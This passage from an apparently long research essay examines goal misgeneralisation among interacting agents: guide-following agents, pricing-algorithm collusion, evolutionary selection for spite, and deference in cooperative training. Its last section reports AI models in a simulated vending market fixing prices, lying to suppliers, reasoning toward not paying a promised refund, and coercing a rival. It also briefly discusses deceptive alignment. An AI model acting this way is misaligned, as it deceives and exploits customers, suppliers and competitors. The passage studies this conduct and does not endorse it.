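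The training reward was correct, and the agent received its past rewards as an observation, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. But it had never encountered a bad guide. In training, visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner required nearly the same behaviour. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore found the result unsurprising, and proposed training with a variety of experts, including some with different objectives. Clumsy guides were much less of a problem, as the agent could still succeed by following an expert whose movement was half noise, although it had never encountered noise in training either.

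Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) point out in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the researchers had not designed the agent to fail in this way. The failure is therefore better evidence than a demonstration built to produce the effect, though it concerns one type of agent in one type of task.

This experiment is a multi-agent case because the partner's choices affected the outcome. Replacing the partner turned a good score into a very bad one, even though the spheres, rules and rewards stayed the same. But the interaction was minimal, since the partner was a bot that followed a fixed plan, did not react to the agent and gained nothing from misleading it. We can therefore learn about trust in a new co-player from the experiment, but little about bargaining or competition.

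It is also unclear whether the agent could have achieved the intended goal, since without a reliable guide it had to find the right order alone. In a simpler training run, with four spheres in a small flat world, Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent eventually learned to find the order by experiment. The agent in the anti-expert test came from a different run, in which the tasks kept getting harder. It could not solve the task without the bot and may never have learned to experiment. However, inability alone does not explain why it kept following while it lost points, because it could have kept its score at 1 by standing still after the first sphere.

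### When co-players adapt to the agent

The anti-expert would have taken the same route whatever the agent did. Real co-players often change their behaviour in response to an agent, so the agent itself can cause the shift. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that most AI research overlooks this.

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities P that govern the next state are fixed and do not depend on the agent's policy π. After deployment, people, institutions and other algorithms observe the policy and adjust to it. The same action in the same state may now lead somewhere else, so P has to be replaced by P<sub>π</sub>, which does depend on the policy. What was a decision process for one agent has become a Markov game. Trivedi and colleagues define the train-test-deploy gap as

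Gap(π) = J<sub>train</sub>(π) − J<sub>deploy</sub>(π)

where J<sub>train</sub> is the total reward the policy can expect if the world behaves as it did in the historical data, and J<sub>deploy</sub> is the total it can expect once others have responded.

In the lake game, for example, suppose the historical data come from seasons in which B always restrained. In those data, overfishing earns A 5 a season and restraint earns 3. If B responds to overfishing by overfishing too, A gets 1 instead of 5, a gap of 4. Restraint earns 3 in both cases, so its gap is 0. Overfishing therefore looks 2 points better than restraint in the data but is 2 points worse when B responds this way.

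Another agent's response can also improve the outcome. Suppose that B always overfished in the historical data but would limit its catch if its partner did. A partner that limits its catch earns 0 on the historical data and 3 after B has adapted, so the gap is −3.

Trivedi and colleagues also claim that the gap tends to grow with capability. They argue that a more capable system exploits the patterns in its data more heavily, which gives others a stronger reason to change the behaviour behind those patterns. They call optimisation self-undermining when a step that improves performance on the historical data worsens it in deployment. Their proof separates what the agent would gain from a step if no one else changed their behaviour from what it loses as others adapt. A growing gap doesn't always mean worse performance in deployment. If the gain is 3 and the loss is 2, the gap widens by 2, but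 the agent is still 1 better off. If the loss is 5, the agent ends up 2 worse off.

The proof assumes that other players' adaptation harms the agent enough to outweigh the gain. This is plausible for phantom restaurant bookings, one of the paper's examples, because the bookings harm others. The assumption fails where players adapt by learning to work together. The paper documents that people and institutions do adapt. For instance, insurers that set premiums by monitoring driving can change how people drive. But the paper does not measure how the gap varies with capability.

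A more capable system also won't necessarily exploit old patterns harder. A capable planner on the lake might foresee B's response and hold back. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy closer to equilibrium leaves less for an opponent to exploit, so better training can shrink the gap. Trivedi and colleagues reply to the point about foresight that nobody can fully predict the responses to a new system, because large deployments create unprecedented situations, people react to the predictions themselves, and behaviours can combine in too many ways to model. This is a good reason to expect some gap, but it doesn't show that better prediction widens it. Their claim is most convincing for systems trained hard on a fixed record to make gains at other people's expense.

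Another experiment by Shah and colleagues, which had no co-player, shows how growing skill can cause a shift. Their agent earned a reward for every tree it chopped, and trees grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, learning to chop faster served both the intended goal, "chop sustainably", and the goal "chop as fast as possible". Once it was skilled, it cleared most of its worlds of trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. In versions where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

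The train-test-deploy gap measures performance. A large gap is not in itself evidence of goal misgeneralisation, since the agent may only have misjudged how others would respond. Adaptation matters for goal misgeneralisation because it takes agents into situations that were absent from training, some of which will be distinguishing situations.

### Rivals who create distinguishing situations

Some co-players have a reason to create distinguishing situations. Suppose such a situation arises by chance in 1% of encounters, and pursuing the proxy goal then lowers the agent's payoff by 0.8. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 per encounter, small enough for designers to miss. If a rival can create the situation whenever it likes, the loss approaches 0.8, 100 times as much. If the rival's attempts succeed half the time, and the situation still arises by chance in 1% of the remaining encounters,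 the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.404.

An agent's average performance under ordinary conditions is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent that has studied it. To exploit a weakness, the opponent must know about it, be able to trigger it, and gain more than it loses by trying. The anti-expert bot had nothing to gain this way. But if only the first visitor to each sphere earned a reward, a competitor that noticed the agent's habit could lead it to the wrong spheres and collect the rewards from the right ones later. A later section assesses one possible remedy, which is to train agents against adversaries that search for such weaknesses.

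The rival need not intend harm. A learning algorithm that tries different moves and repeats the profitable ones could find the weakness without representing the other agent's goal.

### Pricing algorithms with unfamiliar rivals

Research on pricing algorithms provides the most detailed measurements of what happens when trained agents change partners. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that set prices by Q-learning. Each firm's algorithm built up a table of the long-run profit to expect from each price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. After long training together, the algorithms kept prices well above the competitive level (the equilibrium of a single round).

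*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that Calvano and colleagues gave their trained algorithms new partners and let them continue learning. On a scale where 0% is competitive profit and 100% is monopoly profit, their profits fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered as the algorithms learned.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested trained algorithms with learning switched off. With their training partners, the algorithms scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. With unfamiliar rivals whose training had differed only in its random seed, they played competitively on average, and more rounds did not help. In another test, where the new rival also had different costs from the old one, scores dropped by 72% on average, although the same profits were still available. With learning switched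 back on, the algorithms could restore fairly high profits, but only after a very large number of rounds.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 1,024 trained pairs, using an index of prices instead of profits, where 0 is again the competitive level and 1 is monopoly. The index fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 across 2,000 new pairings. It was barely higher, at 0.138, when the new partners had settled on the same price in training.

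Other kinds of rival have a similar effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a trained Q-learning algorithm with an agent based on a language model, and sustained collusion did not emerge whether or not the algorithm could continue learning. Each run lasted only 1,000 rounds, however, and Luo and colleagues put the time that rematched Q-learning algorithms need to recover at about 40,000. Faster learners might need less. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn to collude much sooner than Q-learning does. (Language-model agents can also collude with one another, as Claude agents did in a case that a later section describes.)

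Collusion can also survive a change of partner if firms choose their algorithms expecting such changes. Luo and colleagues let each simulated firm select both a trained policy and a rule for updating it during play. Every type of algorithm they tested had at least one collusive equilibrium when firms had equal costs. For Q-learning, shorter interactions weakened collusion, and unequal costs reduced it substantially.

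Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible reply to each trained algorithm, assuming that the algorithm never changed. Switching to that reply would have raised the long-run profit of the algorithm's partner by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. The calculation gives an upper limit on what a real competitor could gain from an opponent with a fixed policy, because it assumes complete knowledge of that policy. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* also found that best-responding rivals could often exploit policies trained with one family of algorithms, while some Q-learning policies were hard to exploit. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) concluded that trained pricing algorithms appeared "easy to fool" and would be a significant risk to any firm that used them without close supervision.

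### Goal or capability?

The breakdown of collusion may not be goal misgeneralisation, because it is hard to name a different goal that the algorithms competently pursued. It resembles goal misgeneralisation in that the training signal was each firm's own profit, which is what the firm wanted, and the algorithms earned much less profit in a new situation. Their customers would be better off, but the definition concerns the designers' goal.

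The goal "keep prices high together" does not fit well with how the pricing algorithms tested by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso behaved. When they faced a grim-trigger rival that started with a high price, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four rounds and never returned to cooperation. An agent that wanted high prices would have kept cooperating. The goal "undercut the rival" does not fit well either, because the algorithms' reactions to a rival's price were only weakly related to the most profitable reactions. The average correlation was 0.18, and in some algorithms the relation was negative.

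A more likely explanation is that the algorithms had not learned what to do in the situations a new partner led them into. As training went on, they experimented less and visited an ever narrower range of prices, so much of each table was based on a handful of trials or none. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that the same table can hold an effective rule for punishing undercutting by writing one in by hand. A lack of room in the table therefore does not explain the failure, but this does not show that the trained algorithms had learned such a rule.

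Shah and colleagues count a system as having a capability if a little further training brings it out, compared with learning it from scratch. Luo and colleagues report that the original training took about 1.5 million rounds, so recovery in 40,000 takes less than 3% as long. By this generous standard, the algorithms might count as capable of colluding with new partners. But before recovering, they still would not be competently pursuing any particular goal, so the case is better described as a capability failure. The sphere-following agent is different because "follow the partner" correctly predicts where it goes whether its guide is good or bad.

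The algorithms in one variant come closer to having a stable goal. Eschenbaum and colleagues let them see only their own last price, not their rival's, and those that learned to charge high prices kept doing so with new partners. "Keep the price high" describes their behaviour with both the original and the new partners. Such an algorithm might well hold its price and lose sales if a new rival undercut it. But we could not conclude that its goal was at fault, because an algorithm that cannot see its rival's price has little means of responding to it.

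## Which wrong goals competition and cooperation select for

Agents' play in training can be consistent with several goals, but each agent acquires only one of them or a mixture. Which it acquires depends partly on the network's inductive biases and partly on selection, which here means any process that keeps or reinforces whatever scores well. Economists have modelled selection among strategic players for decades, and in many of their models, selection favours players whose goal differs from the score used to select them.

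### The indirect evolutionary approach

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this method in 1992. Each player chooses the actions that best satisfy its preferences. These actions lead to material payoffs, such as money or offspring, and players with higher payoffs become more common. Selection therefore acts on preferences only through the material payoffs they bring. For a trained agent, the preferences correspond to its goal and the material payoffs to the training signal.

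Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and each lets an AI agent choose how much to produce. If they produce q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> units, the price is 12 − q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>, and each firm's profit is the price times its own output. The designers want profit and reward the agents for exactly that. A profit-seeking agent's best response is to subtract its rival's output from 12 and produce half the result, so two such agents settle at 4 units each.

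Suppose instead that A's agent maximises its lead, meaning its own profit minus its rival's, or (12 − q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>)(q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>). The lead is zero when q<sub>A</sub> equals either q<sub>B</sub> or 12 − q<sub>B</sub>. It is largest halfway between those two outputs, when A produces 6 units, whatever B produces.

| A's goal | B's goal | What B believes about A | Output (A, B) | Price | Profit (A, B) |
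|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | A seeks profit | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| Lead | Profit | A seeks a lead | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| Lead | Profit | A seeks profit | 6, 4 | 2 | 12, 8 |
| Lead | Lead | Makes no difference | 6, 6 | 0 | 0, 0 |

When B knows A's goal, A earns more profit by trying to out-earn B than by trying to maximise its own profit. This wrong goal commits A to producing 6 units whatever B does, so B cuts back to 3. If A sought only profit, it could announce that it would produce 6, but B would have no reason to believe it, because A's most profitable response to 3 units would be 4.5.

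Suppose that firms meet at random, can all see one another's goals, and that only these two goals exist. While lead-seekers are rare, they earn about 18 and other firms earn about 16, so lead-seekers spread. As they spread, they meet one another more often and earn nothing from those meetings. The two goals do equally well once lead-seekers make up 2/11 of firms (about 18%), at which point every firm earns 14.7 on average.

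Such a lead-seeking agent would meet the definition of goal misgeneralisation if its owner moved it to a market where rivals could not see its goal. The designers rewarded profit correctly, but the agent would competently secure a lead, earning 12 to a rival's 8, when it could have earned 16. Unlike in CoinRun, the proxy goal earned more than the intended goal when it first appeared, so longer training of the same kind would not remove it.

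### Whether others can observe the goal

If B sees A's goal in a fraction p of encounters, and A knows when this happens, a lone lead-seeker earns 12 + 6p on average. That exceeds a profit-seeker's 16 only if p is above two thirds. A less spiteful agent, which maximises its own profit minus a tenth of its rival's, earns 16.48 when B sees its goal and 15.96 when B does not, so it earns more than a profit-seeker if B sees its goal more than about 8% of the time.

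Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoff, some degree of distortion benefits the player. As in the example, a slight distortion moves the player only slightly from its best action, where the payoff curve is flat, so the player loses little payoff directly (0.04 in the example) and can gain more from the change in the co-player's behaviour. The theorem assumes that players observe one another's preferences perfectly and choose from a continuous range of actions, though the paper gives an example in which distortions survive noisy observation.

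Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, calculate which preferences selection produces in one family of games. A player that does x while the other does y gets x(α − x − by), so b measures how much each player's activity harms the other. Each player also puts some weight on the other's payoff. For any nonzero b between −0.5 and 0.4, the whole population converges to a weight of −b / (2 + b). This weight is mildly spiteful when b is positive and the players harm each other, and mildly altruistic when b is negative and they help each other. At b = −0.4, for example, players value a point for the other at a quarter of a point of their own.

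The two firms have b = 1, outside the range in which the paper proves convergence. But the formula still gives a weight of −1/3, at which neither firm gains by changing its weight alone. Selection for profit would then leave each firm producing 4.5 units and earning 13.5, less than each of two ordinary profit-seekers would earn.

Beliefs can evolve in the same way. Heifetz and colleagues find that, with the same payoffs, selection favours players who overestimate α, which represents demand in the market example. The bias disappears only if nobody ever observes it or if the players do not affect each other. An agent that floods a market may therefore have the intended goal but overestimate demand.

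These advantages depend on agents being unable to fake a goal. A profit-seeker that passed for a lead-seeker would face a rival producing 3 units, respond with 4.5 and earn 20.25, more than the real lead-seeker's 18. Fakes would become more common, and rivals would have less and less reason to cut their output.

The models so far also limit which goals can arise. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed every possible preference, and *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends their analysis to players with different roles. If players observe one another's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. At any other outcome, newcomers with a "secret handshake" can invade by treating the existing players as those players treat one another but doing better among themselves. In the two-firm market, newcomers could produce 4 units against profit-seekers,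 for the usual profit of 16, and 3 units against each other, for 18. Visible goals can lead to mutual spite, with profits of 13.5 each, or to full cooperation, with 18 each, depending on which goals are available. The theory does not cover which of those goals a neural network would learn.

If players cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and players who simply want the material payoff have the advantage. But Tu and Juang give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable if there is any chance, however small, of seeing the other player's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that stability depends on how informative the observation is. If signals of a player's preferences are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching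 alone) is stable, however often the signals arrive.

When preferences are hidden, selection favours pure selfishness only if players meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, prove that the stable preferences otherwise mix selfishness with a kind of morality, which is to do what would give the best payoff if everyone did the same. The weight on morality depends on how strongly players tend to meet others with the same preferences. With no such tendency, the firms produce 4 units each. With a weight of one half on morality, they each produce 3.43 and earn 17.6, and with full weight they each produce 3 and earn 18. A developer that scored each candidate model by how well its copies did together would be selecting under the most extreme form of this tendency, because each model would meet only copies of itself.

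Which goals succeed also depends on the variety of games. Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, let several types of player compete across thousands of random two-action games with payoffs from 0 to 10, without seeing one another's types. Against payoff-maximisers, other payoff-maximisers averaged 6.63 and lead-maximisers with the same beliefs averaged 6.30. Against lead-maximisers, the averages were 7.45 and 7.12 respectively. The most robust type minimised its worst-case regret. It behaved the same way as a payoff-maximiser whenever it had definite probabilities for what the other player would do, but it was the only stable type if even 1% of players lacked such probabilities and played safe. A proxy goal of this kind would be very hard to spot in training.

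### From evolution to machine training

The economic models compare goals by the payoffs that players with those goals earn after everyone has adjusted. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts an agent in small steps, against co-players as they currently behave. If the rival is producing 4 units, a step from 4 towards 6 lowers the agent's reward, and training reverses it. The lead-seeker's advantage appears only if the rival reacts within the period over which the agent collects its reward, or if developers choose between finished agents by their results.

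This can happen even if the rival can't see the agent's goal. Suppose the rival starts at 4 units, sees the lead-seeker produce 6, and produces 3 from then on. The lead-seeker earns 12 in the first round and 18 in each later one, so from the fourth round onwards its total exceeds that of an agent earning 16 every round. An agent trained over long interactions with adaptive rivals could therefore face much the same selection as one whose goal was visible.

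Simulations in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) support the distinction between fast and slow selection. A selfish learner accepts a change of strategy only if it raises its own payoff. A second kind of learner raises the pair's total payoff while the two payoffs are close, and narrows the gap when they are not. In a repeated game where each player could give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 2, two selfish learners cooperated in only about 6% of runs. Most pairs cooperated when the second kind of learner replaced one of them, because it found strategies that made cooperation the selfish partner's best reply. Selfish learning won when learning rules evolved as fast as strategies, but other learners invaded it in many classic games when the rules evolved more slowly.

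The winning rule in this repeated game is more generous than selfishness because a partner responds to conditional generosity by cooperating. In the two-firm market, the winning goal is more hostile than selfishness because a rival responds to aggression by backing down.

### Selection on relative score

So far, selection has depended on how much each agent earns. Developers could instead pair up agents and keep whichever earns more. A lead-seeker then beats a profit-seeker by 18 to 9 if its goal is visible and by 12 to 8 if it is hidden, so it is kept in either case. Lead-seekers also keep their advantage once they are common. Two lead-seekers earn nothing and tie, but a profit-seeker that meets one still loses, so profit-seekers cannot return. Selection ends with every firm earning zero.

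If the developers wanted profit, this is misspecification, because they selected for something else. Goal misgeneralisation can occur when the score is correct but the training games are zero-sum. In a game that divides a fixed number of points, "raise my score" and "lower my rival's score" lead to the same play. The two-firm market would then be a distinguishing situation, because an agent trying to lower its rival's score could produce 8 units against the rival's 4, driving the price to zero and leaving both with no profit.

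The reward for harming others usually shrinks as the group grows. Suppose sabotage lowers the saboteur's score by 1 point and the victim's by 4, and selection compares each agent's score with the average of the others. With two agents, sabotage improves the saboteur's relative score by 3. With three, the other agents' average falls by only 2, so the gain is 1. With five, the gain is zero, and in larger groups sabotage lowers the saboteur's relative score, because the bystanders share the benefit of the victim's loss.

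Harm that falls on every rival at once does not spread out in this way, but in the market it weakens for another reason. When n profit-seeking firms compete, each produces 12 / (n + 1) units. One extra unit from a single firm costs that firm 1 point and costs each rival 12 / (n + 1). The firm's lead over each rival grows by 3 with two firms, by 1 with five and not at all with 11. (A smaller increase would still bring a small gain.)

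The relevant group is the set of agents compared during selection, which may be much smaller than the population. For example, a tournament that ranks 1,000 agents by their wins and losses in one-on-one matches still rewards each agent for harming its opponent in each match.

### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite. One is the commitment device seen in the two-firm market. They expect this pressure in games like Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The more likely one driver is to keep going, the less the other gains by also keeping going. The pressure is also more likely where agents can observe one another's preferences.

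Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, as under relative scoring or in zero-sum games. Competition could select for spite in this way even where goals are hidden, because the selection does not depend on other agents' beliefs or reactions.

Imitation is a third route, because a model trained to copy people may copy someone who retaliates without gaining by it. Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, a mistake that a model could learn from transcripts. If the demonstrations contain spite, the training signal is at fault. It would be goal misgeneralisation if every act of retaliation in the data had served a legitimate purpose and the model learned to retaliate whether or not it served one. Hammond and colleagues list undesirable dispositions from competition and from human data among the risks of multi-agent systems.

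The last route is through other failures of generalisation, which could enlarge a small pressure towards spite or create spite without one. A desire to punish may be simpler to learn than a calculation of which punishments would deter, and training does little to correct punishments that agents never use. Macé and colleagues point to religious doctrines of eternal torment as a human example of retribution that no one would have predicted from evolutionary pressures alone.

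Spite can take several forms. An agent may be hostile to everyone, only to those it thinks have wronged it, or only to members of some group. Macé and colleagues suggest that training in rival teams with scarce resources could encourage the last of these. Retaliation alone is not enough to show spite, since an agent that wants only its own long-run payoff will sometimes punish to deter. The four routes are hypotheses about mechanisms, and Macé and colleagues do not estimate how often each would operate. They say that evidence on how developers actually train their systems would change how much importance they give to the problem. (A later section covers changes to training that might discourage spite.)

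### What cooperative training may select

Fully cooperative training, in which all agents share one reward, removes the incentive to harm co-players. It may still favour deference to peers, the proxy goal of the checking agent imagined earlier, although this is an inference from how such training works. Suppose a team earns 1 point for a right answer, and an agent can either adopt its partner's proposal, which is wrong 2% of the time, or check it, which deducts 0.03 points. Adopting the proposal earns 0.98 points on average, and checking it earns 0.97. An agent that wants right answers and an agent that wants to agree with its partner will therefore both adopt the proposal.

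If a new partner is wrong 30% of the time, agreement earns 0.70 and checking still earns 0.97. An agent with the intended goal would start checking once it noticed the errors. An agent that had learned to value agreement would keep agreeing, much as the sphere-following agent kept following a bad guide while it lost points.

Cooperative training can also produce an agent that values the joint payoff when its owner wants it to protect one side's interests. Two firms that each maximise joint profit can produce 3 units each and earn 18 each. If one of these firms instead faces a rival that maximises only its own profit, it cuts its output whenever the rival expands, keeping the total at 6 units. In the only equilibrium, it produces nothing while the rival produces 6 units and earns 36. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to maximise their own firm's profit but trained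 it only with partners that shared the market fairly.

### Whether early proxies shape final goals

The points above concern the goals that score well during training. Macé and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet use those goals to predict which goals a highly capable system will end up with. They consider two accounts of training.

In one account, the agent first acquires a loose collection of proxy motivations, which later combine into a coherent goal. By then, the agent understands its training well enough to earn high reward strategically, so that it can pursue the goal later. After that, reward no longer distinguishes a spiteful goal from a harmless one, since an agent with either would behave well. Reducing spite would therefore require predicting both which proxies a given training process produces and how those proxies combine into a final goal. The second prediction may be harder,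 because an agent might learn "harm others in such-and-such circumstances" and still end up with a goal that retains none of it.

In the other picture, early history has no lasting effect, and only the training objective and the network's inductive biases matter. A less spiteful objective might then produce a less spiteful agent, but only if those biases do not favour deceptive alignment and the agent's goal generalises to new situations as intended.

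Macé and colleagues were not confident in 2023 that developers could reduce spite in a misaligned system under either picture, but they thought that current knowledge did not rule it out and that some measures might take few enough resources to be worthwhile. Evidence against their approach would include a finding that networks trained for a long time in mixed-motive games never form motivations about whether other agents get what they want.

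### Human generosity and revenge

Human behaviour is a disputed test case for these ideas. In anonymous one-off experiments, many people give money to strangers, and many pay to punish those who treat them unfairly, although neither can benefit them later. If they are acting on habits that evolved in repeated dealings, their behaviour is close to goal misgeneralisation. The comparison is loose because evolution has no designer, so the "intended goal" can only mean reproductive success.

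Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011) explain one-off generosity as a by-product of selection for repeated dealings under uncertainty. People can seldom be sure that they will never meet someone again, and wrongly assuming they won't is much worse than wrongly assuming they will. Suppose the partner in the lake game shows restraint until the agent fails to. An agent that treats a one-off season as the start of a long relationship loses 2 points, getting 3 instead of 5. An agent that treats a long relationship as a one-off loses 16, getting 14 instead of 30. Restraint is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a long relationship is above one in nine. In the simulations by Delton and colleagues, selection favoured agents that cooperated even in encounters they had judged to be one-off.

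Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reject the idea that people help and punish strangers, even when this leaves them worse off, because they misapply habits suited to repeated dealings. They argue that people distinguish well between one-off and repeated dealings, since they behave differently when they can build a reputation. They also argue that our ancestors often met strangers they were unlikely to see again. Selection would then have acted on the tendency to help and punish in such encounters, and its survival suggests that it is an adaptation, perhaps because groups whose members had it did better.

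The evidence on reputation does not settle the dispute, because Delton and colleagues would also expect people to respond to such cues and to remain somewhat generous when the cues point to a one-off encounter. Evidence of how often our ancestors met strangers, and at what stakes, would be more decisive but is much harder to establish.

Revenge is just as ambiguous. Macé and colleagues cite a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which reports that people fit a punishment to the offence more than to its deterrent effect, and that in experiments they retaliate against partners they know they will not meet again. Macé and colleagues conclude that vengefulness either generalised poorly from deterrence or arose for other reasons. However, people would behave similarly if vengefulness were a commitment device. A threat of revenge deters best if the avenger would carry it out even with nothing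 left to gain, so vengefulness may deter very well even in people who never think about deterrence.

### Selection among deployed agents

Selection can continue after training, as users and companies copy the agents that succeed and drop the rest. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In their main example, all copies in a generation face the same environment, which rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce, and the others disappear.

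A copy has the best chance of succeeding, 80%, if it always chooses the task. But if all copies do so, the whole line dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, so its chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1%. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If every successful copy leaves two successors, that line grows by about 21% a generation.

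In a test environment that rewards only task completion, however, the task-only agents win. Whether they have misgeneralised depends on why conduct went unrewarded. If the test included conflicts between task and conduct and rewarded the task each time, the reward was misspecified. If no conflicts arose, "complete the task" and "complete the task within the rules" earned the same reward, and the agents first face a situation that distinguishes the two goals in deployment. The copies in this example do not bargain or respond to one another, so it shows the effect of a shared environment but not of strategic play. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but caution that these do not establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

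Agents have a more direct way to spread in a model by Ely and Szentes (2024). *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) summarises the model as one in which AI systems run machines that make copies of themselves. Systems that promote their own copying can spread at the expense of useful production, especially when people cannot fully see what the systems are doing. Transparency therefore restrains the wrong goal in this model, whereas it gives the wrong goal an advantage in the two-firm market.

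In Ao and Wu's own model of cooperative commitments, people choose between an AI agent that can never defect in a prisoner's dilemma and one that can, and each sees which agent the other chose. Some people want to cooperate if the other side does, but they cannot recognise one another, so without AI they may all defect. The constrained agent solves that problem by making cooperation credible, but it also exposes its users to selfish people, who can see that it will not retaliate. With the payoffs of the lake game, the selfish user gets 5 and the constrained agent's user gets 0. Selfish preferences therefore spread among the human users, and selection eventually drives demand for the more cooperative agent to zero, even though no AI system in the model acquires a wrong goal.

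When people only sometimes see which agent the other side is using, they abandon the constrained agent sooner, and cooperative preferences decline less. A constraint that occasionally fails can last longer, because its users keep most of the trust it brings them and sometimes get to defect, but cooperative preferences then erode further. Ao and Wu find that letting people refuse to deal with users of unconstrained agents can stop this erosion. Everyone may then adopt the constrained agent, and selfish people no longer earn more than cooperative ones. But the same game has other equilibria in which selfish preferences still spread.

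## What language-model agents do after training on strategic tasks

Economic models make it plausible that competition selects for wrong goals, but they don't show that this happens in trained networks. Developers now train language models on tasks that involve selling, bargaining and dealing with hostile agents, so researchers can check more directly by observing what the models do afterwards. Bad conduct after such training counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is competent, the training signal was correct, and a wrong goal explains the conduct better than the prompt (the text that gives the model its task). Few published cases clearly meet all three conditions, largely because developers disclose little about how they reward their models.

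### Claude in a simulated market

Vending-Bench 2 is a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. An agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, and customers almost always buy the cheapest drink.

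Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the best performance on Vending-Bench 2 at the time, but its methods worried the company. Anthropic reported that the model fixed prices with other players, took advantage of one in a desperate situation, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity. The model also promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then reasoned its way towards not paying. An early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was even more aggressive. According to Anthropic, this version turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices.

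Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Training in business and in resisting adversarial agents** | Yes | No |
| **Lying and attempts to control rivals** | Found | None found |
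| **Price-fixing** | Found | Found, but less often |
| **Money sent to fraudulent suppliers** | Little | About 30 times as much |
| **Final balance, maximum reasoning effort** | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| **Final balance, high reasoning effort** | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the lies, cartels and threats disappeared with the training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deception and power-seeking had gone, but that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels. In one run it agreed to fix prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

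Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. It paid suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 paid, and in one run it sent over $9,000 to a supplier for an overpriced "membership". Gullibility explains only part of its lost income. At maximum effort it reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. Its balance was 73% below that of Opus 4.7 at maximum effort and 27% below at high effort, where this problem was smaller.

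### What explains the lies and the cartels

Opus 4.7 was clearly competent, so the difficulty is in telling whether its behaviour came from a wrong goal, the prompt or the reward. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells agents to "do what it takes to maximize profits" and that only their bank balance counts. The Arena prompt tells them to outperform their rivals and warns that all but the most profitable will be shut down. Anthropic considers the Vending-Bench 2 wording an unusually direct invitation to single-minded optimisation, but is not certain how much it contributed to the behaviour.

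Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents with identical costs competed on price, each seeking to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Fixing prices served the goal the agents had been given, as it did for the German petrol stations. It serves the Arena's instructions less well, because two rivals that raise their prices together may both earn more without either getting ahead. Controlling a rival's supply serves those instructions much better.

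The prompt cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because different models respond differently to the same contest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Something in how the developers trained these models must account for the difference, but that need not mean any of the models learned a wrong goal.

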